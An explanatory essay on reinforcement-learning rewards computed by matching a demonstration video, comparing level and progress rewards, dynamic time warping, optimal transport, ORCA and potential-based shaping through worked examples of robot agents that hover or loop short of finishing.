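# Rewarding progress along a demonstration rather than the current level of match

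## Rewards computed by matching a demonstration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. One approach, common in robotics, computes the rewards from a demonstration, such as a video of somebody doing the task properly. During each attempt, software compares the agent's observations so far with the frames of the video and gives a reward based on how well the two sequences match. Researchers call this matching "alignment", in the sense of aligning two strands of DNA rather than aligning AI systems with human values.

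The software can give a reward at every step for the share of the demonstration that the agent has matched so far, or only when that share changes. This choice can determine whether the agent finishes the task or stops three quarters of the way through and keeps collecting rewards.

### Agents, episodes and returns

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it knows, and training changes this rule. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as success or a fall, or when time runs out, and the next episode starts afresh.

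The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^(t−1). The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the average over any randomness in the environment or the policy. Training that works well enough will settle on whatever behaviour maximises this average, even if nobody intended it.

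Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that could go on for ever, and it favours speed. In a worked example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a single reward of 1 at the end. That reward is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0.9, the values would be 0.21 and 0.17, a much steeper loss. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 in effect plans about ten steps ahead.

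### Why take the reward from a video

A reward that defines success is called the task reward, and its most faithful form is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. The problem is that a learner rarely receives it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first points are about 100 steps from the start, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so random play almost never finds them. A robot faces the same difficulty in a long task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a success signal at the end does not show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

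The usual remedy is a denser reward, which gives the agent some reward before it completes the task. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically find such rewards through an ad hoc search, trying formulas until the agent both learns faster and does better at the real task. The formulas can become elaborate. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, and wrote separate rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting. The terms cover the distance to the cube, the angle of the gripper, the contact of the finger pads and the height of the lift, with weights from 1 for good gripper alignment to 500 for height. A different object or task would require new terms and weights.

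A designer can avoid much of this by using a video. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018), Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues took one recording of a person playing *Montezuma's Revenge* and placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame. A neural network turned each frame, and each screen the agent saw, into a list of numbers, giving similar moments in the game similar lists. Whenever the agent's screen matched one of the next two checkpoints closely enough, the agent received a reward of 0.5. With this reward, the agent reached human-level play in *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other notoriously hard games, even without the game's own score.

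The requirement that a checkpoint be one of the next two matters a great deal because a demonstration and an attempt seldom run at the same speed. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this difficulty in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*. Their demonstrations contain only images, with no record of the demonstrator's actions, and may pause for a long time or rush through a movement that the robot can only make slowly. Comparing the tenth frame of the attempt with the tenth frame of the video is then pointless, but the agent can still pass through the same stages in the same order at its own pace.

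### Order and history

A subgoal is a frame or stage of the demonstration that the agent should reach in order. The matched prefix is the series of subgoals, starting from the first, that the agent has reached in order. If the agent has reached subgoals 1 and 2, the matched prefix has length two. Reaching subgoal 4 before subgoal 3 does not lengthen it.

In Stick-push, one of the tasks that Huey and colleagues use, a simulated arm has to grasp a stick and then push a bottle to a target with it. The demonstration could be reduced to four subgoals: gripper at the stick, stick in the gripper, stick against the bottle, and bottle at the target. An agent that pushes the bottle with its bare gripper may produce something close to the last image without having done the task. With one version of their reward, which gives partial credit for near matches, Huey and colleagues saw the trained arm go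 straight for the bottle and ignore the stick. The arm begins each episode close to the stick, so it could get some credit for the early frames without grasping anything, and matching the later frames earned a high reward.

Some matching methods ignore order. Optimal transport treats each video as an unordered set of frames and pairs the frames of two videos to minimize the total difference between paired frames. Huey and colleagues built a small grid world in which one agent visits the demonstrated cells clockwise, the correct order, and another visits them in reverse. Optimal transport gives both agents the same reward. When a task depends on order, more training cannot fix this, because the reward itself is wrong.

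A reward that respects order has to depend on history. A photograph of the bottle at its target, for example, may not show how the bottle got there. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same observation can belong to different stages of a task, and that the agent's progress may depend on which subgoals it completed earlier and whether it has since undone any of them. The reward at step t is therefore a function of the demonstration and all the observations o₁ to o_t, and cannot in general be a function of o_t alone.

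A reward that depends on the matched prefix fits poorly with the usual theory, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. If the agent can't observe the matched prefix, two situations that look identical to it can give different rewards. The clean solution is to include the length of the matched prefix in the state. Aytar and colleagues did something close to this by giving their agent its distance to the next two checkpoints. In their robot-arm experiments, Huey and colleagues gave the agent the fraction of the episode that had elapsed, and found that this worked reasonably well in practice. They call it an empirical trick, which seems fair, because two attempts can be at the same moment of the episode but at quite different points of the demonstration.

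### Paying for the level or for the change

Let the degree of match after step t be m_t, which ranges from 0 (nothing matched) to 1 (everything matched). At each step, a level reward gives the agent m_t, while a progress reward gives it m_t − m_(t−1), the change since the previous step. If an agent matches half of the demonstration and then does nothing for ten steps, it receives 0.5 at each of those steps under the level reward and 0 under the progress reward.

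Level rewards are common, partly because many matching methods score each frame and the obvious choice is to use that score as the reward. Dynamic time warping, an old technique for aligning sequences that run at different speeds, and ORCA, the ordered matching rule that Huey and colleagues propose, both lead to rewards of this kind.

An agent rewarded for its current level of match can hover, staying at a partly finished stage because it keeps collecting reward there. Nouri and colleagues at first rewarded their robot arm for absolute height during the lift. The arm hovered at an intermediate height, collecting reward at each step, and never completed the task. Their method uses no demonstration, but rewarding height created the same incentive as rewarding the degree of match. They fixed the problem by rewarding only height above the highest point the arm had already reached in the episode.

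Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the rewards in *Fiatlux* to avoid this trap. *Fiatlux* is a simulated test in which a humanoid robot moves a ladder under a lamp, climbs it and changes the bulb. For each distance that matters, such as that from the old bulb to the disposal crate, they compute the share of the starting distance that the robot has covered and reward the change in that share. Approaching the crate earns reward, retreating loses it, and standing still earns nothing. They give the bonus for a finished stage, such as "bulb in socket", only once. The bulb stays in its socket, so a reward at every step would make it worthwhile to leave the job unfinished until time runs out.

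An agent can also learn to loop, repeatedly losing and regaining the same progress because each regain is rewarded. In Stick-push, the arm could repeatedly pull the stick back from the bottle and touch the bottle again. A rule that rewards every gain in the match and ignores every loss encourages looping. If the rule also penalizes losses, whether looping is worthwhile depends on how the penalty compares with the reward for the later gain after both are discounted.

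*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how much the choice between rewarding level and rewarding change matters when the match is to a real demonstration. Its system compares the last few frames of an attempt with every short clip of one successful demonstration and takes the position of the best-matching clip as the current progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 when a sufficiently confident match lies further along than any before it, and nothing for returning to an earlier point. For comparison, Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained agents using the raw similarity to the best-matching clip as the reward at every step. These agents did worse across nine simulated manipulation tasks.

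That result favours rewarding change, but it does not isolate the effect, because the weaker version differed in two ways. It gave a reward at every step, and it ignored how far along the demonstration the agent was. Raw similarity measures how closely the agent's view resembles some part of the demonstration, regardless of which part, so an arm that never leaves its starting position scores well by matching the opening clip. A fair comparison would use the same matching method in both versions and vary only how the match is rewarded.

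### The standard example

A small example task has a demonstration with four subgoals. If the agent has matched k of them in order, the degree of match is k/4, and before the first step it is 0. A subgoal counts as matched only while the agent maintains it, so k can fall. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, the value that Huey and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, and the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1). An episode ends when the agent matches the fourth subgoal, or after 20 steps if it never does, whereas their robot-arm episodes last 125 or 175 steps.

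Three behaviours compete:

- The finisher matches one subgoal at each step and is done after step 4.
- The hoverer matches three subgoals in the first three steps and stays there until time runs out.
- The looper also matches three in three steps, then loses the third subgoal at step 4, regains it at step 5, loses it again at step 6, and continues in this way.

In the stick and bottle example, the hoverer holds the stick against the bottle and never pushes, while the looper keeps tapping the bottle. The table gives the number of matched subgoals, k, after each step.

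| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | … | Step 19 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (end) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hoverer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | … | 3 | 3 |
| Looper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | … | 3 | 2 |

The three behaviours are identical up to step 3, so any difference in return must come from step 4 onwards. At step 4 the finisher receives one more reward, for the best match, and its episode ends. The hoverer and the looper can receive rewards for seventeen more steps. Discounting reduces a reward at step 4 to 73 per cent of its original value and a reward at step 20 to about 14 per cent, but seventeen small rewards can still add up to more than one large one.

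Comparing the three returns under a given reward rule shows whether the finisher gets the highest return of the three in this example. Ruling out a fourth behaviour that would beat them all requires a general result. The best-known candidate is the theory of potential-based shaping, which describes a way to add rewards to a task without changing which policies are best.

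## Level rewards: dynamic time warping and ordered coverage

Many systems that learn from a video use no shaping and simply pay the agent for its current degree of match. In the standard example, the finisher then earns 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in its four steps. After discounting, its return is

0.25 + 0.45 + 0.61 + 0.73 ≈ 2.04

The hoverer earns the same first three rewards, worth a total of 1.31, and then 0.75 at every step from 4 to 20. The discount weights of those seventeen steps add up to 6.07, so its return is 1.31 + 0.75 × 6.07 ≈ 5.86. The looper, alternating between 0.5 and 0.75, still reaches 5.05. An agent that kept track of time could do slightly better than the hoverer by waiting at the third subgoal until step 19 and matching the fourth at step 20, for a return of 5.90.

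### What the end of the episode contributes

The finisher does badly mainly because its episode ends when it succeeds. If the episode continued to step 20 and the finisher held the fourth subgoal throughout, it would earn 1 at each of the seventeen steps it spent there, and its return would be 7.38, higher than the hoverer's. Ten steps at the fourth subgoal would be enough to overtake the hoverer.

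If success has to end the episode, the designer could make the last reward larger. In the example, it would have to exceed 6.25 instead of 1. Without a time limit, it would have to exceed 0.75/(1 − γ), which is 7.5 at γ = 0.9 and 75 at γ = 0.99, so a bonus that is large enough at one discount factor can be too small at another.

Another fix is to subtract 1 from every reward, so that each reward becomes a penalty for whatever is still missing. Finishing then stops the penalties, so an agent that finishes gets a higher return than one that doesn't.

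| Behaviour | Level reward, success ends the episode | Level reward, episode runs to step 20 | Level reward minus 1, success ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 2.04 | 7.38 | −1.40 |
| Hoverer | 5.86 | 5.86 | −2.92 |
| Looper | 5.05 | 5.05 | −3.74 |

The subtraction causes a problem because failure can also end an episode. A robot that throws itself to the floor at step 1, with nothing matched, incurs a total penalty of 1, less than the finisher's 1.40. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can determine what the agent learns when the agent can influence that length.

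Real systems rarely have a clean count of matched subgoals, so they use a measure of how different two images are and a rule for pairing the attempt's frames with the demonstration's. Huey and colleagues compare several such rules, and the choice of rule affects which kinds of unfinished behaviour receive high rewards.

### Optimal transport

Let c(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the attempt and frame j of the demonstration. Optimal transport gives every frame of the attempt an equal weight, 1/T if there are T frames, and every frame of the demonstration an equal weight, 1/m if there are m. It then looks for a plan μ, where μ(i, j) is the amount of weight that frame i shares with frame j. The best plan uses up all the weights on both sides and has the smallest total distance. The reward for step i is

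r(i) = −Σⱼ c(i, j) · μ(i, j)

A perfect match thus earns 0, and everything else earns less.

The formula doesn't depend on order, so agents circling a grid clockwise and anticlockwise earned the same reward. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a smaller example in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*. A demonstrator stays in one place for two frames and then moves to a second place. An agent that goes to the second place and comes back has the same three frames in a different order, so it gets a perfect score despite ending where it started. Fu and colleagues also point out that the transport plan depends on the whole attempt, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on what the agent does later.

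### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW), which comes from speech recognition, restores the order. It pairs the first frame of the attempt with the first frame of the demonstration and the last with the last, and never steps backwards in between. It picks the valid pairing with the smallest total distance, and the reward formula is the same as before. Any number of frames of the attempt can share one frame of the demonstration, so an agent is not penalized for being slower than the demonstrator, which is the purpose of the method.

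An agent that stops also loses very little reward. Huey and colleagues give a counterexample in a grid world, where one agent reaches all the subgoals and another gets stuck at the second. DTW pairs most of the stuck agent's frames with the second subgoal, where the distance is zero, so the two agents receive equally high rewards.

In the standard example, the penalty for stopping falls on the last step, where it is heavily discounted. Suppose the distance is 0 if a frame matches a subgoal and 1 if it does not. The hoverer's frames through step 19 align with the first three subgoals at distance 0. Only its last frame has to align with the fourth subgoal, which adds a penalty of 1 at step 20, where the discount weight is 0.135. The finisher has no penalty, so it wins, but only narrowly. If the move from the third subgoal to the fourth takes one extra step in which the arm matches neither,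 the finisher gets a penalty of 1 at step 4, where the weight is 0.73, and the hoverer wins.

Longer episodes make this worse. At the start of a 125-step robot-arm episode in Huey and colleagues' work, the last step has a weight of about two millionths. An agent near the end does have a reason to move quickly to the last subgoal, but it can do so only if it has already learned how.

This failure also occurred in training. In Lever-pull, a task in which a simulated arm has to pull up a lever, an agent trained on the DTW reward got stuck at an intermediate subgoal.

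### TemporalOT

Fu and colleagues kept optimal transport but restricted which frames it can pair. In their method, TemporalOT, frame i of the attempt can only be paired with frames i − k to i + k of the demonstration, for some window size k. They also compare short runs of frames rather than single ones, which makes the distances less noisy. By using this window, they assume that the agent and demonstrator move at about the same speed.

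When they do, it works well. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with two demonstrations per task, TemporalOT agents succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts on average. Agents trained with plain optimal transport averaged 28 per cent with γ = 0.99 and 36 per cent with γ = 0.9. Agents rewarded only for success averaged 21 per cent, although they did far better than agents trained with any of the video rewards on two of the tasks, locking a door and opening a window.

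In Huey and colleagues' counterexample, the demonstration's subgoals lie several cells apart, but the agent can move only one cell at a time. An agent that stays for two steps at each early subgoal and never finishes earns more reward than one that moves steadily and completes the task.

The equal weights cause this problem, and plain optimal transport has them too. They give each of the four subgoals room for exactly five of the twenty frames. If the finisher in the standard example holds the fourth subgoal until step 20, it spends one step at each of the first three subgoals and seventeen at the fourth. With the same distances of 0 and 1, only eight of its frames match their assigned subgoals, so its total transport cost is 0.60. The hoverer does slightly worse at 0.65. An agent that spends five steps at the first subgoal, five at the second and ten at the third, and never reaches the fourth,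 has a cost of only 0.25. Optimal transport thus rewards dividing time as the demonstrator did, even if that leaves no time to finish.

### Ordered coverage

ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment", is the rule that Huey and colleagues propose instead. It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates the probability that the agent has reached all of them in order. The estimate starts from the distance d between the agent's current frame and subgoal j:

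P(t, j) = exp(−λ · d)

P is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a speed that λ controls. The coverage C(t, j), the estimated probability that the agent has by step t reached subgoals 1 to j in order, follows from a recursion:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t−1, j) and P(t, j) · C(t, j−1)

The first term is the coverage the agent already had. The second is its coverage of the subgoals up to j − 1, multiplied by how well it matches subgoal j now. Coverage of the first subgoal is the best match to it so far. Coverage never falls because the recursion keeps the larger term.

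With m subgoals in total, the reward at step t is

C(t, m−1) · P(t, m)

Suppose there are three subgoals. The agent has come close enough to the first for P = 0.9, then to the second for P = 0.8, and now matches the third with P = 0.5. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If it drifts away from the third subgoal until P is 0.2, the reward drops to about 0.14, but the product for the first two stays at 0.72.

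In most robot tasks the agent should stay at the last subgoal once it is there, so ORCA's reward uses the present match for that subgoal and the remembered coverage for all the others. Huey and colleagues decided against rewarding C(t, m), the coverage of the whole demonstration, because it cannot fall. With that reward, an arm that pushed the bottle onto its target and knocked it off one step later would keep collecting the full amount until the end of the episode. (A quantity that cannot fall is more attractive as a potential, where the agent is rewarded for changes in it.) Because the coverage of earlier subgoals is kept, undoing one of them does not lower ORCA's reward unless it also worsens the match to the last frame.

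ORCA gives the right answer in all three grid worlds. Huey and colleagues also give two general results, each comparing the rewards of two attempts at a single step. First, an agent that reaches a subgoal after completing the previous one earns more than an agent that reaches it after skipping the previous one. Second, an agent that moves towards the next subgoal earns more than an identical agent that stays where it is.

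The second result is sound when the next subgoal is the last one. For earlier subgoals the proof has a gap, because a step towards the next subgoal can be a step away from later ones, which also affect the reward. Suppose four subgoals lie on a line at positions 0, −2, 2 and 3, with λ = 1, and the agent is at 0. If it stays, its coverage of the first three subgoals is e⁻⁴ and its match to the fourth is e⁻³, so the reward is e⁻⁷, or 0.0009. If it moves to −1, towards the second subgoal, the coverage is still e⁻⁴ but the match to the fourth drops to e⁻⁴, and the reward falls to e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, even though the move was correct. Something similar could happen whenever a robot has to move away from the goal to fetch a tool.

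Neither result covers the return over a whole episode, which again depends on how the episode ends. If the hoverer in the standard example stays at the third subgoal with full coverage and a match of p to the fourth, it collects p at every step from 4 to 20, for a discounted return of 6.07p. The finisher collects 1 at step 4 and stops, for a discounted return of 0.73, so hovering wins if p is above 0.12. For the robot-arm tasks, Huey and colleagues set λ to 1 and used cosine distance, which is at most 2. This makes p at least e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the hoverer would always win. Their episodes avoid this because they continue after success, so the finisher collects 1 per step while the hoverer collects p.

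### The experiments

Huey and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks, from pressing a button to pushing a bottle with a stick. For each task they took one video of a hand-written expert program, kept the first fifth at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. They used a standard image network to measure the distances between frames. Each agent trained for a million steps, and its score was the number of steps it spent in success divided by the expert's number. An agent faster than the expert can score above 1.

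They also tested four tasks in which a simulated two-legged robot had to move its arms into a given pose while standing. The demonstrations were ten still images, interpolated between the starting pose and the final one. Standard image networks were too noisy, so they trained a network to predict joint positions from an image, reduced the reward when its predictions were uncertain, and added a reward for staying upright. Scores on these tasks are the number of successful steps out of 120.

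The comparison included two versions of ORCA. One trained on the ORCA reward from the start, while the other trained on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training, to encourage it to spend some time on every subgoal. A simple threshold baseline rewarded the agent for the number of subgoals it had completed plus its closeness to the next one, much like the level reward in the standard example.

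| Reward | Meta-World, altered speed | Meta-World, original speed | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA from the start | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA after TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

With altered speeds, ORCA performs far better than every other method. The crude threshold rule comes second, ahead of all three frame-matching methods. DTW comes last, although it was made for sequences of different speeds. At the original speed the results are less clear, and plain optimal transport beats ORCA without pretraining.

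For the two-legged robot, the paper highlights a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method. It treats TemporalOT as the best, but plain optimal transport scored more than twice as high. The improvement over optimal transport is still large, at about threefold for the pretrained version and fourfold for the other.

The effect of pretraining depends on whether TemporalOT makes progress on the task. At the original speed it does, and pretraining raises ORCA's score from 0.33 to 0.57. On the two-legged robot, TemporalOT nearly always fails, so half of the training is wasted. When the task is to hold both arms out at shoulder height, pretraining lowers the score from 73 to 8.5. The Meta-World averages for altered speeds are almost equal with and without pretraining, but individual tasks differ widely in both directions. Pretraining raised Stick-push from 0.46 to 1.25, because the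 robot stopped reaching for the bottle without the stick, and lowered door opening from 1.60 to 0.89.

Another odd result on door opening is that ORCA from the start scored 1.60 with the sped-up video but 0.00 with the original. This may be because the original has many more frames. ORCA multiplies one factor per frame, so with a long demonstration, even a good attempt earns a small reward, and skipping a single frame lowers that reward by only a small fraction.

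In further tests on three tasks, ORCA still outperformed TemporalOT when Huey and colleagues varied the demonstration speeds more, though pauses in the demonstration hurt ORCA more than rushed stretches did. The agents that failed had usually learned the general movement but missed a detail, such as lining up the gripper with the object. Conference slides by Huey, Wang and colleagues report that ORCA also outperformed the other rewards when there were several demonstrations.

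All of these agents, including ORCA's, were rewarded for a level. The results are good evidence that the matching rule matters a great deal and that a better rule can prevent much of the hovering that DTW encourages. They don't show how well ORCA's coverage would work if the agent were rewarded for changes in it.

### When holding on is the task

The two-legged robot's arm poses are the strongest case for a level reward. The robot has to raise an arm and then keep it up without falling over for the rest of its 120 steps, so a reward for being in the right pose at each step is very nearly the task reward itself. A progress reward would reward raising the arm but give nothing for the hundred steps of balancing that follow. The agent's only reason to hold the pose would be the penalty for losing it, and a variant that ignored losses would have no such penalty.

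The same goes for hovering a drone or keeping a door pressed shut. In such tasks there is no reason to end the episode at success, and a level reward also encourages speed, since each step saved in reaching success is one more step at the full reward. Huey and colleagues' scoring method suits these tasks because it counts every step spent in success. Fu and colleagues check only whether the task is solved at the last step, which suits tasks that are finished once the goal is reached.

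A level reward can still make an agent too cautious in these conditions. Suppose that in the standard example the episode continues after the final push, but the push works only with probability q, and a failed push loses all progress permanently. Holding the third subgoal earns a safe 0.75 per step, and trying for the fourth earns an average of q per step, so the agent should try only if q is above 0.75. Under a reward for success alone, it should try at any q above zero. The agent does have a reason to hover here, since a robot that might fall over has something to lose. But the 0.75 threshold comes from how the designer spaced the rewards, regardless of how bad a fall would be.

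### Repairs that keep the level

Before ORCA, much of the same team tried to fix DTW in *Time Your Rewards*, a 2024 workshop paper by Wang, Huey and colleagues. They used soft DTW, a smoothed version of the method, and added a cumulative bonus to the reward. This made training more stable and raised the success rate. Their stated reason for the bonus was reward hacking, where an agent earns reward without doing the task, rather than hovering in particular. A bonus that grows with the agent's progress gives more reward for a later stage than an earlier one, which DTW alone does not. But if the agent collects the bonus at every step, it has the same weakness as the k/4 in the standard example, because an agent that collects three quarters of the bonus for seventeen steps earns more than one that collects all of it once.

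In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed the discount factor and left the reward alone. They had noticed that a robot arm trained by optimal transport to put a basketball through a hoop would sweep the ball aside and move its empty gripper to the hoop, so that most frames still matched the demonstration. Attempts that did pick up the ball earned more reward at first, but the arm soon dropped the ball or got no further, and it lost more reward in the later frames than it had gained. When the researchers cut the demonstration off after the grasp, the arm quickly learned to grasp.

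Their remedy is to begin training with a low γ, so that late rewards hardly count, and to raise it as the agent improves. To judge improvement, the software finds the most similar demonstration frame for each frame of the attempt and looks for the longest series of these that runs forwards. If the nearest frames are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest such series has five members, for example 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. If this length is close to what two expert demonstrations achieve against each other over the first k + 1 steps, k goes up by one. The discount factor is then

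γ = 0.2^(1/k)

which gives the first reward after step k a weight of 0.2. For k = 10, γ is 0.85, and for k = 100 it is 0.98.

The method had the best final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and it also beat optimal transport with each of four fixed discount factors. Fu and colleagues later ran it with two demonstrations and a goal that moved between episodes. It averaged 35.9 per cent, while optimal transport with γ fixed at 0.9 averaged 35.5. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a lower γ than the usual 0.99, and the schedule may matter more in some set-ups than in others.

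Liu and colleagues observed skipping ahead, but their schedule does little to prevent hovering. In the standard example, the finisher beats the hoverer only if γ is below about 0.25. The formula gives γ = 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 2, so the incentive to hover would return almost immediately and grow as training continued.

Idling is an explicit target in Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*. Their system improves a robot's ready-made control model without retraining it. At each step it looks up a similar moment in a store of earlier attempts, and a small added network corrects the model's action. The network earns reward if the robot's next view resembles what came next in the stored attempt. A robot with a good view could collect this by standing still, so the reward has several further terms:

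r = w₁·s + w₂·max(0, p) + w₃·(1 − u) − w₄·s·u·max(0, ε − p) − c

Here s is the similarity of the new view to the stored next view, and p is the gain in similarity over the previous step. The similarity between the robot's own last two views is u, so u = 1 means nothing moved. The weights are w₁ to w₄, ε is a small tolerance, and c is a fixed penalty per step. The first term is a level reward. The second rewards progress, the third rewards movement of any kind, and the fourth penalizes being close to the target view without moving or improving.

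Wu and colleagues did see idling. In one attempt that they plot, the robot makes progress, idles for a while near a good view as the penalty lowers its reward, and then moves on. This robot was already subject to the penalty and only paused, which is weaker evidence than if an agent trained without the penalty had stopped for good.

Whether the penalty for standing still is large enough depends on the weights. For a robot that doesn't move, u is 1 and p is about 0, so the formula reduces to s·(w₁ − w₄·ε) − c. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, w₄ would have to be twenty times w₁ to cancel the level reward, unless the per-step penalty c makes up the difference. Otherwise, the robot still earns a reward for standing still near a good view, though a smaller one than before.

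## A count of matched subgoals paid by potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping uses a number Φ, the potential, that rates how promising a situation is. At every step the agent receives, on top of the task reward,

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

In the standard example, the natural potential is the share of subgoals matched in order, Φ = k/4, where k is the number matched. With γ = 0.9, matching the first subgoal earns 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225, the second earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2, and the third earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. Losing the third subgoal gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.3. This is a progress reward, except that the designer multiplies the new degree of match by γ before subtracting the old one.

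### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a policy is optimal for the task reward plus F if and only if it is optimal for the task reward alone. This holds for every potential, including a badly chosen one.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let Φ₀ be the potential at the start and Φ_t the potential after step t. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

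(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1))

The first bracket adds γΦ₁ and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ₂ and the third takes that away. Every potential between the start and the end cancels like this, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

γ^T · Φ_T − Φ₀

The agent can't influence Φ₀, because it has not yet acted. If the task goes on forever, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the first term vanishes, provided the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of every terminal state to 0. In both cases, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ₀, to the return of every episode from a given starting state, so it can't change the ranking of policies.

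Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, shows that shaping also lowers every policy's expected return from any later state s by Φ(s). A policy that falls slightly short of the best one without shaping therefore falls short by the same amount with it. This is useful in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that neither has the form of F nor simply rescales the task reward will make a worse policy optimal in some task. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that although only potential-based rewards are safe in every environment, a designer who knows more about a particular environment may be able to use another kind safely. The level reward is one such kind, since it favours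 the finisher in the standard example as long as success doesn't end the episode.

### Keeping the count in the state

The length of the matched prefix, k, must be part of the state here too, because the theorem requires Φ to be a function of the state. If the agent sees only the camera image, the same view of the bottle may occur with k = 3 in some attempts and k = 0 in others. With a terminal potential of 0, shaping adds −0.75 to the rest of the return when k is 3, and nothing when k is 0.

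If the agent has mostly tried action A when k was 3 and action B when k was 0, it will rate B higher by up to 0.75, even when the two actions are equally good for the task. An agent that can observe k keeps separate estimates for each value of k, and shaping lowers the estimates for A and B equally at each value.

The telescoping sum doesn't depend on what the agent can see, so the ranking of whole policies stays the same even if k is hidden. But hiding k harms learning, because many algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, and they can't do this properly if they treat two different states as the same.

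Ng and colleagues already used a counter of this kind in one of their experiments. An agent in a grid had to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The state recorded which flags it had collected, and the potential was

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each completed subgoal raises the potential by a fifth of t, just as each one raises it by a quarter in the standard example. The 0.5 presumably allows for the agent being, on average, halfway to the next flag. Ng and colleagues found that potentials of this kind could shorten learning substantially.

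In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Grześ and Kudenko used a planning program to generate the subgoals. Their agent moves through a maze of seven rooms and halls, collects up to six flags and takes them to a goal. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, however many flags it has, so the agent can easily settle for too few. The planner uses the connections between areas and the locations of the flags to produce a sequence of moves and pick-ups that collects them all. The potential is the number of the plan step the agent has reached. The state contains the agent's position and the flags it has collected.

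The agent will often be in states that are not in the plan. If these states all had a potential of 0, the agent would lose reward whenever it left the plan, and it could get stuck if the plan was wrong, for example because two rooms were not really connected. Grześ and Kudenko therefore let the agent keep the potential of the last planned step it had reached. This could also help an agent that finds a better route than the one in its demonstration. However, it makes the potential depend on the agent's path again, so strictly speaking the state should also include the last planned step.

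Plan-based shaping outperformed both learning without shaping and a simpler potential that counted flags in any order. The simpler potential draws the agent to the nearest flag, while the plan accounts for the maze's layout.

A reward machine generalizes the counter. It has a set of stages, events that move the agent between them, and a reward for each move. The standard example would need five stages, for k = 0 to k = 4. *Reward Machines* (2020) presents a way to compute a potential automatically from the value of each stage, which is the best discounted return available from it. If finishing earns 1 and every subgoal takes one step, the values for k = 0 to 3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these values as the potential, each correct step earns 0 and each wasted step earns a negative reward. The calculation uses only the machine, not the environment, so the result is the same whether a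 subgoal takes one step or fifty.

A camera-based system may also be unable to determine with certainty whether the agent has matched a subgoal. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles this by having the agent keep a probability for each stage of the reward machine. The potential is a function of those probabilities, and stages closer to the end have a higher potential.

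Bahrpeyma points out that potentials based on plans, machines or probabilities are fixed functions of a larger state, even though their values change as the agent makes progress. So the original theorem covers them. Potentials whose formula changes during training need a separate argument.

### Hovering and looping

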